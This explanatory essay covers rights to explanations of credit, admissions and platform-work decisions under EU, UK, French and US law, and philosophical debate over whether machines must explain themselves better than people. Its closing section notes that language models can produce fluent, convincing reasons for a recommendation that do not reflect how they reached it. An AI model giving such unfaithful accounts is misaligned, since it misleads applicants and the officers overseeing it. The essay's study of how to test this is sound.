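EU data protection law requires organisations to explain some decisions, depending on how the decisions were made. A loan applicant is entitled to an explanation if a computer refuses her by itself, but she may not be if an officer seriously considers her file before refusing her, even if the officer never tells anyone why.

### The word "solely"

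Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let people ask for a human to intervene, express their point of view and contest the decision.

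Article 15 entitles anyone to find out what an organisation does with their data and to ask for a copy of it. The right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", which CK used against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, is narrower because Article 15 links it to the automated decisions described in Article 22. Organisations must provide this information "at least in those cases", but the article doesn't clearly require it in others.

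A lender that takes more care over an application can owe the applicant less of an explanation. Suppose two lenders use the same scorecard and both refuse an applicant because she scored 560. One does it automatically, so it must explain in terms she can understand how it used her missed payments. At the other, an officer with the power to overrule the scorecard spends ten minutes on the file and decides to agree with it. She can ask this lender for her score and the payment record it holds, since both are data about her, but Article 15 gives her no clear right to know how the record produced the score or what the officer thought of it.

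The rule sensibly aims to stop machines from making important decisions with nobody in charge, and other laws already govern many decisions that people make. *What's in the Box?* found that European public bodies generally have to give reasons for their decisions, whether or not they use a computer. But private lenders and employers often have no such general duty. For their customers and job applicants, the GDPR in effect relies on the person in the loop to make an explanation unnecessary or to provide one voluntarily.

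A lender must still explain an automated refusal if its officer approved it without properly reviewing it. But the applicant can't see how the officer worked, because the lender holds the records. To get an explanation, she may first have to persuade a regulator or a court that nobody properly considered her case.

An officer can also be meaningfully involved without understanding the part of the decision that mattered. She might carefully check an applicant's income, employment and identity, find nothing wrong, and still refuse the application because the score is below 600. It would be hard to call this decision solely automated, but explaining it would require knowing how the scorecard produced the score.

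### When the lender buys the score

SCHUFA, the German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a loan to an applicant known as OQ, the applicant asked SCHUFA about the data behind the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

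If SCHUFA had been right that it decided nothing, OQ might have had nobody to ask for an explanation. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score, but the lender, which made the decision, generally wouldn't have known. And if one of the lender's employees had considered the application, the lender could have said that its decision wasn't solely automated.

The EU's Court of Justice closed much of this gap on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The judges were concerned that a narrower reading would let companies avoid Article 22 and leave people unprotected.

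Under the court's ruling, OQ's right to an explanation therefore no longer depended on what the lender's employee did, as long as the lender relied heavily on the score. The agency, which had the information, had to provide the explanation.

The court didn't specify how strongly a lender must rely on a score for the ruling to apply. A bank that refuses 97 of every 100 people with low scores clearly qualifies. A bank that refuses 60 of them might say that its staff also consider other factors, and an applicant who knows only about her own refusal would struggle to dispute that. The case also concerned a score bought from another company, whereas the lender in the loan example calculates its own. That lender can't claim that it doesn't know the method, but it is less clear whether its scoring would count as a separate decision from the officer's.

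### The British version

The United Kingdom has replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which came into force on 5 February 2026. Article 22A writes into law the test of meaningful human involvement, which the older wording left to interpretation. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the organisation reached the decision by profiling. Article 22B restricts solely automated decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records.

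Article 22C requires an organisation that makes a significant decision by solely automated means to give the person information about it, let her make representations, and enable her to obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards don't apply if a human was meaningfully involved in the decision. Article 22D lets ministers make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement. They could therefore remove the safeguards from a class of decisions by treating a light form of review as meaningful, or extend them by specifying that such review isn't enough.

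British organisations now have much more freedom to automate decisions that involve no sensitive data. A lender that kept a loan officer in the process mainly because the law restricted automation could now automate refusals and send applicants the required information. That might suit applicants, who could still ask for a person to review the decision.

A person who reviews an automated decision may make a second decision without an explanation. Suppose a bank's computer refuses an applicant, the bank corrects her payment record, and a reviewing officer then refuses her because the officer thinks the rent is too high. On a literal reading, Article 22C entitles the applicant to information about the computer's refusal but not about the officer's, which is now the one that matters.

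### Proposed changes to Article 22

The European Commission proposed its own changes to Article 22 in November 2025, in its Digital Omnibus package. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal turned a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions, and that it let companies treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision.

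The member states' first compromise seemed to drop the redesign of Article 22, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the change. A later draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), reopened the article in May. It kept the wording of the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, but its preamble said that a company may automate a decision that a human could also make.

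The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks on the final law can begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position. The existing Article 22 applies until the EU adopts a final text.

The Commission's proposal and the May draft both kept the word "solely". They differed over when a company may make a decision without human involvement, but neither would have given the applicant a new right to an explanation if an officer had considered her file.

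### How France replaced an algorithm with panels

The French government responded to complaints about a university admissions algorithm by putting people in charge. Students who pass the baccalauréat, the French school-leaving exam, are generally entitled to go to university, but some courses have too few places. From 2011, a national system called Admission post-bac (APB) chose among the applicants to courses that weren't supposed to select on merit.

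The Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020), the constitutional court's commentary on a later case, explains how APB worked. APB ranked applicants by education district, then by the order of their preferences, then by family situation, and assigned random numbers to those still tied. It then sent out offers automatically, and the universities had no control over them.

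In August 2017 the French data protection authority, CNIL, ordered the ministry to correct several breaches of the law. One was that APB made its decisions without any human involvement. Another was that applicants who challenged a result received a standard letter that mentioned the excess of applications and the criteria in the statute, but not the algorithm.

The ministry could have corrected the second breach without correcting the first, because APB was simple. It could have written to a rejected applicant, "You live in the right district and listed this course first, but so did 900 people for 600 places, and your random number was too high." She might have been furious about losing a place to a lottery, but she would have known why she was rejected.

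Parliament instead replaced APB in March 2018 with Parcoursup, in which universities examine the applications themselves. For each oversubscribed course, a panel of staff sets detailed criteria, assesses the applicants and recommends to the head of the institution how to answer each one. The head then decides. This corrected a serious weakness in APB, which had ignored what applicants had studied and how well they had done.

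Parcoursup still has a national algorithm, but it mainly puts the offers in order, using the universities' rankings and quotas for groups such as scholarship students. The ministry published information about it on 21 May 2018. Senator Jacques Grosperrin had already pointed out that the code would be of very limited interest, because it wouldn't reveal how a university had ranked the applicants. For that, people needed to see the tools that the panels used.

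Those tools were mostly spreadsheets. The ministry provided one, which half of the courses used in 2019. It multiplied applicants' marks by coefficients the panel had chosen, took account of a form their teachers completed, and had a compulsory column for the panel's own assessment. Panels could raise a mark by hand if they left a short comment.

Accounts differ on how much the spreadsheets determined the panels' decisions. Parcoursup's ethics committee said that they only produced a provisional ranking, which set the order for reading files and helped panels deliberate. It said that calling them "local algorithms" was wrong. The national audit office, the Cour des comptes, found in February 2020 that panels' work was increasingly automated, and that the settings they used didn't always match the expectations universities had published.

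### What the panels could keep secret

French administrative law would normally have required universities to explain these tools. Unlike the GDPR, it covers decisions that rest only partly on an algorithm. On request, an authority must tell the affected person:

- how much the algorithm contributed to the decision, and in what way;
- which data it processed and where they came from;
- the settings and, where relevant, the weights applied to her situation;
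- the operations it carried out.

A caseworker's involvement doesn't change the duty to explain, although legally protected secrets can limit it. But the French law that created Parcoursup exempted universities' admissions panels from this duty, to protect the secrecy of their deliberations. It treated universities as having met their duties if applicants knew they could ask for the criteria and methods used to examine their applications, and for the educational reasons behind the decision. When the Senate tried to remove the exemption, the government replied that the procedure always required human intervention, and that removing the exemption would weaken the panels' deliberations.

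The students' union UNEF asked the University of the Antilles for its sorting procedures and source code. A court in Guadeloupe ordered the university to hand them over, reasoning that Parliament had restricted only what applicants could see. On 12 June 2019 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, overturned that ruling. It held that only applicants could request information, and only about the criteria and methods used on their own applications. The university could still choose to publish its tools.

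UNEF then challenged the exemption itself, in cases against the universities of Réunion and Corsica. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020) recognised a constitutional right of access to administrative documents, but held that Parliament could limit that right to protect the panels' independence. The court relied on several safeguards, including that people made the decisions. Universities didn't have to use algorithms, and if they did, the panel and then the head of the institution still had to assess each application on its merits.

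The same court had been much stricter in June 2018 about decisions that public bodies leave entirely to an algorithm. An authority may not let an algorithm decide alone if disclosing how it works would reveal a protected secret. But a university panel may use an algorithm and keep its workings secret, partly because the panel is involved in the decision.

The court did attach a condition in 2020. It thought that keeping all information about the criteria from everyone except applicants would go too far once admissions had finished, so each institution must publish the criteria it used and, where relevant, say how far it relied on algorithms. A 2021 decree required institutions to publish these reports on the Parcoursup site. The reports help journalists and future applicants, but they don't explain any particular refusal.

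A refused applicant had a month to ask why. According to the Conseil constitutionnel, the university could tell her how it had ranked and weighted the criteria, and which criteria an algorithm had used. That could be a good explanation if the panel chose to include enough detail.

Suppose a panel gives maths a coefficient of 5, French a coefficient of 2 and the teachers' form a coefficient of 3, all marked out of 20. An applicant with 12, 17 and 14 averages 13.6, and the last person admitted has 14.0. One more mark in maths would have given her 14.1. If the panel sends her the coefficients and the marks it used, she can do this calculation herself, and she may notice that somebody typed 12 instead of 15. If it tells her only that her science results weren't strong enough, she can't find the mistake, even though the reason is true.

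There is a good case for keeping some of a panel's work secret, because its members might be less frank about an applicant's personal statement if she could read their remarks. But that reason doesn't apply to coefficients chosen before anyone has opened a file. France's official defender of rights, the Défenseur des droits, argued in 2019 that universities could publish their criteria and how they applied them without revealing what a panel thought of any applicant. The court accepted Parliament's view that the criteria couldn't be separated from the assessment of each application. That view makes most sense if panels adjust their coefficients after seeing which applicants rank highest, and applicants would have a strong interest in knowing about such adjustments.

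Later practice also weakens the argument for secrecy. In a 2023 parliamentary question, *Problèmes de transparence de Parcoursup*, Latombe asked whether the government would finally make institutions publish their local algorithms. The ministry answered that panels had to give reasons to rejected applicants who asked for them, but did not have to disclose their algorithmic tools. It added that every course now stated the weight of its criteria before students applied, and that institutions published more than 11,000 reports a year. This suggests that universities could disclose their weightings, at least in broad terms, without ending deliberation.

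When Parcoursup replaced APB, French applicants gained a right to ask for reasons, instead of the form letter APB had given them. But they lost the protection that had applied to automated decisions. In 2017 CNIL was able to fault the ministry for failing to explain APB. In 2019 it recommended that universities tell applicants about the logic of their algorithms, but described this as optional because the GDPR didn't require it for decisions that weren't fully automated.

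### Laws that apply whether or not a person decides

Lawmakers can avoid this problem by linking the duty to the use of a system, or simply to the refusal. Several laws do so:

| Law | When it applies | What the person can get |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | An organisation bases a significant decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
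| EU Consumer Credit Directive (2023) | Automated processing forms part of a credit assessment | An explanation of the assessment, including the logic of the processing and its effect on the decision |
| EU Platform Work Directive (2024) | An automated system makes or supports a decision about a platform worker | An explanation and, for the most serious decisions, written reasons |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations | A lender refuses credit | The specific principal reasons |

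Under Article 86 of the AI Act, the organisation that uses the system has to provide the explanation, so the lender can't send the applicant to its software supplier. Whoever answers the applicant has to know both what the officer decided and how the officer used the score. An answer such as "The officer saw your score first, and nothing in the file changed her mind" would honestly describe the system's role, but it would leave out the missed payments, which seem to be among the main elements of the decision.

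Article 86 covers only AI used for purposes on the Act's list, such as credit scoring, recruitment, university admissions and public benefits, and applies only if no other EU law already provides the same right. A scorecard whose points people set by hand may not count as AI, and the same is probably true of a French panel's spreadsheet. Article 86 was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU amended its AI rules on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The amendments postponed the main duties for listed high-risk systems until December 2027. This may also delay the benefit of Article 86, which covers only high-risk systems.

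The Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, would help the loan applicant more directly. It covers any credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, so it would apply even though the officer spent ten minutes with the file. The applicant can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation, express her point of view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision.

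The directive calls all of this a right to "human intervention". This wording reflects the common assumption that a person will be able to explain the assessment. But the directive also states what that person must explain, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. If a lender's officer sees only the total score, the lender would have to give the officer the breakdown or pass the request to someone who has it.

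The Platform Work Directive, which EU countries must put into national law by 2 December 2026, demands the most from the people involved. It applies to companies like Uber, which organise work through an app, and covers systems that only support decisions as well as those that make them. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The company must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and reply within two weeks if the worker asks for a review.

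The company must also provide a contact person with whom the worker can discuss the facts, circumstances and reasons behind a decision. This person must have the competence, training and authority for the job. An employee who could only read a suspended driver his ratings wouldn't meet these requirements.

The directive can make a company appoint a contact person to explain a decision, but that person doesn't have to be the manager who suspended the driver. The contact person depends on what the manager knew about her own reasons and wrote down. If the manager acted because of a passenger's complaint but recorded only "low ratings", a well-trained contact person will give the driver a clear but false explanation.

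By contrast, American credit law doesn't rely on a conversation with anyone. A lender must notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a completed application, and either give the reasons at once or tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them. The reasons must be specific. Under the regulations, a lender can't just cite internal policies or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. "Your score was too low" would therefore be unlawful as a statement of reasons, even if an officer said it.

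The official commentary on these regulations requires lenders to state the factors they actually considered or scored. It also suggests two ways to pick the main reasons from a scorecard. A lender can find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below all applicants. The choice can change the answer, as these invented figures show:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
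|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 45 | 70 | 90 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 50 | 45 |

The applicant is 25 points behind people who just passed on her payment record and 30 behind on her credit history, so credit history comes first. If she is compared with all applicants instead, payments come first, because she is 45 points behind on those and 25 behind on credit history. Since lenders can list several reasons, she would probably learn about both. But the lender doesn't have to say how each factor counted against her, or that she would have passed without the missed payments, so she could learn less from the notice than from a good counterfactual explanation.

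The commentary also covers lenders that combine a scorecard with human judgement. If the applicant fails the scorecard, the reasons must come from it, and the officer can't replace them with a concern about affordability that played no part. If the applicant passes the scorecard but the officer refuses the application, the reasons must be the factors the officer reviewed. A computer can print the notice in the first case, but in the second the lender has to ask the officer, and the notice will be accurate only if the officer knows what led to the refusal.

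## Whether people explain better than machines

A lender that must explain why it refused an applicant can consult its scorecard or ask its loan officer. Many applicants would rather hear from the officer, but officers can be wrong about their own reasons. Philosophers disagree about whether it is fair to expect machines to explain their decisions better than people can explain theirs.

### The charge of a double standard

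In 2018 a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British Parliament, considered AI systems that could substantially affect someone's life. It said that nobody should use one unless it could generate "a full and satisfactory explanation" for its decisions. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, object that people can't meet this standard either. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

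1. People can't observe much of what produces their decisions, and they often make up reasons afterwards without realising it.
2. We nevertheless accept the ordinary reasons they give, such as "he didn't have enough experience".
3. Machines can give reasons of much the same kind.
4. How much explanation a decision needs depends on what is at stake, and not on who or what makes it.

Some authors conclude that it is a double standard to demand access to a machine's inner workings when a person only has to give ordinary reasons.

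They use "ordinary reasons" to mean beliefs and desires. If Mary stays at home on Saturday because she spent too much last week and is saving for a house, we understand her decision completely without knowing anything about her neurons. The equivalent for a machine might be a list of the factors that counted for and against a driver who wanted cheaper insurance, or a statement that the driver would have qualified if she had driven less at night.

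Zerilli and colleagues think there should be a legal right to an explanation, but they object to what some people expect the explanation to contain. They also accept that a higher standard for machines would probably be justified if machines became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

The loan applicant could be quite happy with the proposed standard, since the explanation "without the three missed payments you would have scored 615 and passed" meets it.

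The experiments with stockings and photographs show that people can sincerely give false reasons, but not how often officials do. Nobody can say that people are as opaque as machines without comparing how often each gives false reasons for the same kind of decision. Suppose officials give the wrong reason for 10% of refusals and explanation software does so for 40%. Both are opaque to some extent, but an applicant should prefer the official's account, or the software's if the figures were reversed.

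### Why an officer's decision seems easier to understand

The Psychologist describes research by Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) on people's belief that they understand human decisions better than algorithmic ones. The researchers think we "delude ourselves" about how well we understand human decision-makers.

A loan applicant could mistakenly think she knows how an officer reached a decision, because she can imagine doing the officer's job more easily than being a model that combines 315 facts. She would look at the rent and the debts and consider whether the person seemed reliable, so she supposes that the officer did the same, when in this case the officer looked only at the model's score.

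People may also be too easily satisfied when someone offers a reason. Zerilli and colleagues cite an experiment by Ellen Langer and others in which people were more willing to let someone jump a photocopier queue if she added "because I have to make copies", even though everyone in the queue had to make copies.

This is probably part of why a human in the loop appeals to people. An applicant who thinks she understands how officers decide will expect an officer to be able to explain the refusal, and may not notice if the explanation is empty.

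If we accept people's reasons because we overestimate how well we understand them, our acceptance doesn't show that those reasons are good enough. This is a problem for the double-standard argument. We could treat people and machines equally by asking more of people, for example by having officers make notes before they decide, or by checking which pages of the file they opened.

Bonezzi and colleagues conclude that it may harm society to demand more transparency from "inscrutable yet more accurate" algorithms than from the people they would replace. The Psychologist points out that a lot depends on whether the algorithms really are more accurate. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, adds that an accurate system doesn't necessarily lead to accurate decisions if a person makes those decisions using its output.

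In one experiment, people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. Those working alone were right 55.5% of the time. Others could change their answers after seeing advice from a system that was 86% accurate, but they were right only 53.9% of the time, because they usually kept their own answer when the system disagreed. In another, 181 professional recruiters assessed job candidates with help from AI. They did worse with a system that was 85% accurate than with one that was 75% accurate, apparently because they made less effort.

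A lender that gives up explanations for accuracy may therefore end up with neither. Buijsman admits that showing people the output of today's explanation tools has made little or no difference to their performance. In a few studies, however, researchers designed explanations to make a particular task easier to check, and people then relied on the system more sensibly.

### Asking more of machines because they can show more

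In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) defend a higher standard for machines. Their main example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. Software that adjusted the aircraft's angle relied heavily on a single sensor. When the sensor malfunctioned, the software pushed the nose down.

The engineers most need to know that the design allowed one faulty sensor to cause a disaster, because then they can change the design. An explanation that gives an ordinary reason, such as that the software "believed" the aircraft was climbing and "decided" to correct it, leaves this out.

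Both sides agree that important decisions should be as transparent as they can reasonably be made. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that this gives us a reason to expect more of software, because we can usually examine its design more easily than a brain's. They grant that brain processes are sometimes the best explanation of what someone does, as when a neurological disorder makes a person shout obscenities. But we can seldom explain people's decisions this way, and we can't redesign people who decide badly. They add that we are more responsible for what algorithms do, because we can design them as we like. They accept that other considerations could outweigh this, for instance if the higher standard kept a very useful system from being used.

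This reply works well for a scorecard. The lender can easily show the 55 points on the officer's screen but cannot show what she was thinking, so it is fair to expect a fuller explanation of the score than of her judgment.

The Boeing example is less useful for deciding what to tell a loan applicant. Crash investigators need to know how the software works to prevent another crash. Zerilli and colleagues could agree that investigators and regulators should see everything and still maintain that ordinary reasons are enough for someone refused a loan.

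In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill grants for the sake of argument that machines are as transparent as people, but denies that this makes them equally acceptable. He thinks human opacity is fairly safe because people's hidden mental processes are much the same from person to person and change very slowly, whereas AI systems learn from different data, have different goals and change fast. His most extreme example is Nick Bostrom's fear that an AI might turn the universe into paper clips while following its instructions, which no person would decide to do, however little we know about how people decide.

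Discrimination is a more ordinary example. A lender knows that some officers may dislike foreign accents and can watch for it. Hill worries that an opaque system will discriminate, and conceal it, in new ways. It might mark people down for applying at four in the morning, which would penalise night-shift workers, many of whom may be immigrants. He holds people to the same standard, adding that we shouldn't let them make our decisions either if they were as varied and unpredictable as AI.

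Hill may exaggerate how alike people are, but there is a practical difference between fifty officers with different prejudices and one model that repeats the same mistake for everybody. Zerilli and colleagues reply to this kind of point that a supreme court's rulings also affect a whole country, and that we should expect more from any decision-maker, human or not, when more is at stake.

### Stating a reason as a commitment

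In *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, Peters (2022) says that the double-standard argument overlooks what people do after they give a reason. A recruiter who says she rejected a candidate for lack of experience is describing her thinking, but she is also committing herself to that standard. If she hires someone with even less experience the next day, her colleagues will criticise her, so she tends to make her later decisions fit what she said. Even if lack of experience wasn't her real reason the first time, it may become so from then on.

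Tools such as LIME can't make a model conform to the explanations they give, because they describe the model without changing it. Peters imagines a model that predicts reoffending partly from ethnicity, and explanation software that wrongly attributes the prediction to age because the two are correlated in the records. The software will go on being wrong until a programmer notices. A person who had given age as her reason would at least try to decide by age in future.

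Peters also argues that an expert's hunches can be well founded. A doctor may have learned the reasons for a rule as a student, then forgotten those reasons after years of applying it. Her hunch still depends on reasons that other doctors once examined, unlike a correlation that a model found by itself. Peters accepts that experts can absorb prejudices in the same way. Good training is a reason to trust the doctor, but it doesn't give her patient an explanation.

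He claims only that people are sometimes more transparent than machines. That is enough to refute the view that they never are, but Zerilli and colleagues could accept his claim and still object to the House of Lords committee's standard.

As evidence that people live up to their stated reasons, Peters cites a follow-up to the experiment with switched photographs. People who had explained why they chose a face they hadn't actually chosen tended to pick that face when they saw the same pair again. The study of political opinions found a similar effect a week later. So explaining a choice can influence later choices, as he says.

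But these people repeated a choice, which isn't the same as applying a reason. Someone who says she chose a face for its earrings should also favour faces with earrings when she chooses among new ones. A loan officer never sees the same pair of applicants twice, so her reason will help future applicants predict her decisions only if she applies it to new files.

Peters also argues that people rarely accuse each other of acting against their stated reasons, which suggests that they are mostly consistent. This may be true among colleagues who see each other's work every day. But the lack of accusations is weak evidence about loan officers, because an applicant sees only her own refusal. If the officer gives her rent as the reason and then approves three people with higher rents, she won't know to complain.

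A bigger problem for a human in the loop is that the officer can commit herself to an explanation but can't make the scorecard follow it. If she tells the applicant that recent job changes count against people, and the scorecard ignores them, it will go on ignoring them however sincere she was. Peters says that his argument compares one person with one machine and doesn't cover combinations of the two. It therefore applies best to officers who decide for themselves, and hardly at all to those who confirm the recommendation on the screen.

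A lender that uses a simple scorecard also doesn't need to make commitments about how it will decide. If it publishes the table of points, the scorecard will apply those points every time until somebody changes them, more consistently than even a conscientious officer could.

Consistency can also make decisions worse. If a loan officer commits to a reason that doesn't predict who will repay, she will refuse applicants who would have repaid.

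### Having to answer for a decision

The commitment that Peters describes depends on people expecting others to hold them to their reasons, an expectation psychologists call accountability. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed a large body of research to examine when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. The last effect matters because organisations often assume that requiring reasons can only help.

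People who expect to answer for the accuracy of their judgements tend to pay closer attention to information and to change their minds more readily when they should. But researchers have also linked accountability to flawed staff appraisals and more age stereotyping.

One explanation is that people try to please whoever will judge them. In *Do the Right Thing*, a study of professional advertising staff in a simulated meeting, accountability sometimes led people to emphasise the information their audience would find acceptable rather than the most accurate. A loan officer whose manager distrusts people who change jobs would soon learn to mention job changes. She might apply that reason consistently, as Peters expects, but she would be following her manager's prejudice.

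It probably also matters when the officer learns that she must answer for a decision. If she finds out only after refusing the loan, it is easiest to defend the refusal.

Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason‐Giving*, mention that writing down reasons might improve judges' decisions by making them think harder and by letting other people hold them to what they have written. Liu's (2018) experiment, in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, bears mainly on the first of these. He gave serving Chinese judges a case, and some versions included a detail meant to make them dislike the defendant. Judges who had to write down their reasons before deciding were significantly less affected by this detail than judges who went straight to the decision.

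In a second study, Liu found that making judges spend time deliberating had a similar effect. The benefit may therefore come from slowing down, and an officer might get much of it by waiting ten minutes before she clicks "refuse". A third study found that delegating the writing of reasons, as some judges do to their clerks, reinforced the judges' biases. An officer who has a language model write her refusal letters may run the same risk, although the experiment predates such tools.

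These results support only part of what Peters needs. They suggest that writing reasons can improve the decision the judge is about to make, but not that she will follow those reasons in her next case.

They also don't show whether reasons written before a decision are better than reasons written afterwards. A researcher could test this by giving two groups of judges the same case and the same amount of time, with one group writing its reasons first and the other deciding first. Writing first still has the advantage that it can change the decision.

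*Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions* (Liu and Li, 2019) describes experiments in which irrelevant factors influenced serving Chinese judges, who used a range of legal techniques to justify the biased results. Someone reading such a judgment would find proper legal reasons and no sign of the bias.

People may also leave sensible influences out of their explanations. China prohibits judges from citing earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, and in past surveys most judges said that precedents played at most a marginal role. Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2021) gave judges a realistic case to decide and recorded what they read. The judges spent more time on earlier cases than on statutes, and usually read the cases first. The precedents seemed to influence their decisions significantly, but the judges rarely mentioned them.

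This is hard to reconcile with Peters's claim that stating reasons makes people act on them. If it did, judges who regularly justified their rulings by statute alone should have come to rely on statutes alone. The rule seems to have changed what the judges wrote more than how they decided. A lender that gives its officers a list of approved reasons could easily get the same result.

### Starting with the decision or the person affected

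Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, asks what explanations are for instead of comparing people with machines. He thinks we need them partly to run our own lives. If an employer tells an applicant she was rejected because her references are poor, she can find better ones before she applies elsewhere. Otherwise, she may spend a year improving something that didn't matter.

He accordingly defines a system as opaque to someone to the extent that she isn't in a position to grasp what causes its outcomes. Something is a cause if changing it, while leaving the other causes alone, would change the outcome or its probability. The applicant only needs to know what would happen if her payment record were different, not how the computer stores it.

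On this view, even a perfectly fair and accurate system can wrong people by leaving them unable to plan, and so can a human committee that keeps its reasons secret. Vaassen therefore holds that a rejected applicant has the same claim to an explanation whether a scorecard or an officer made the decision.

His view also supports telling people the rules in advance. The loan applicant can't undo her missed payments, but she might have avoided the third if the lender had published the penalty. Autonomy is a weaker reason to explain factors nobody can change, such as age, though an applicant may still need to know about them to challenge the decision.

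Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, also rejects the idea that machines as such must explain themselves. He expects his daughter to explain why she hit her brother, but not why she suddenly started dancing. Only some of what children do calls for an explanation, so it would be odd to demand that they be "explicable" in general. He thinks the same is true of AI.

Robbins's examples of AI whose decisions needn't be explained include software that blocks a bank card until the customer confirms a purchase. Another program monitors emergency calls and alerts the operator to a possible cardiac arrest. It recognised 93% of cardiac arrests, compared with 73% for human operators, and was about 30 seconds faster. Robbins argues that this program can't cause harm, because a caller whose case it misses is no worse off than without it. That is true only if operators still listen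 as carefully as before, and they may not, given that the recruiters made less effort with a better system.

Refusing a loan requires an explanation, and Robbins concludes that lenders shouldn't use opaque machine learning to make that decision. He also sees a problem with requiring explainable machine learning. To judge whether the reasons given are acceptable, the lender must already know which considerations should count. A lender that knows this can write the rules itself and doesn't need machine learning.

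A lender may know that payment records, income and debts are proper things to consider without knowing how much weight to give each. It can use machine learning to estimate the weights from past loans and then print them as a table of points.

Robbins and Vaassen agree that the need for an explanation doesn't depend on whether a person or a machine decides. But Vaassen is concerned with the applicant, while Robbins thinks the main purpose of explaining an algorithm's output is to let the person using it accept or overrule it. He doubts that an applicant could judge whether her debts were high enough to justify a refusal, though he accepts that she should sometimes receive an explanation for other purposes, such as contesting a mistake. A lender could satisfy his main concern by explaining the score to the loan officer and telling the applicant nothing.

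Buijsman also focuses on the decision, and argues that people may use opaque systems for support as long as a person can explain the final decision without referring to the system. Lenders should therefore avoid systems whose output is nearly the same as the decision. For example, a score of 560 with a cut-off of 600 already amounts to "refuse". A system that picks out suspicious payslips is different, because a loan officer can telephone the employer, refuse the loan on the basis of what she learns, and explain that refusal without referring to the system.

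### When machines give reasons in ordinary words

In 2019 it took some argument to show that machines could give the kind of reasons people give. Today anyone can ask a language model why it recommended refusing a loan and get a clear paragraph about rent and missed payments. This removes most of the doubt about whether a machine's reasons can sound like a person's, but it doesn't show that they are true, because a model can produce a convincing explanation without any record of how it reached its answer.

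Hill had already warned that plausible reasons given after the fact could hide parts of a system's workings that would otherwise alarm people. Such reasons could leave an applicant thinking she understands her score, when without any explanation she would at least know that she doesn't.

Plain-language explanations can help a reviewer notice mistakes. Buijsman describes a 2024 experiment by Spatola in which people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot. Some saw only its answers, while others also saw explanations. Those who saw only answers relied on the chatbot more, and continued to do so after it became less accurate.

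Puzzles are an especially favourable case because a good explanation proves that the answer is right. The reader can check each step, regardless of how the chatbot reached the answer. But "I gave most weight to the missed payments" is a claim about what caused the recommendation, and an officer can't check it by reading it carefully.

Fluent answers may also discourage people from checking them. Buijsman cites an experiment with 758 management consultants, some of whom used GPT-4, released in 2023. On a business problem for which the model lacked some of the context, the consultants who used it gave answers 23% worse than those who worked alone. Among those who used it, consultants with brief training did worse than those without. He thinks they probably copied its output more readily. Newer models may make fewer mistakes on such problems, but people would then have less reason to check their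 answers.

Language models also weaken the contrast that Peters drew in 2022 between people and explanation tools. A lender can save the reason a model gives in one case and instruct the model to follow it in later ones. It can then test whether the model does so by changing the relevant fact in other applicants' files, as it could with its loan officers. If the model gives high rent as its reason but recommends refusing almost as many applicants when their files show low rent, that reason does not help predict its later recommendations.

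A model that passes this test would give future applicants much of the predictability that Peters values in people. But the lender would have to impose that predictability, because a model has no colleagues who might criticize it for contradicting itself. The lender would also have to repeat the test whenever its supplier updated the model, because a reason that predicted refusals before the update might not predict them afterward.
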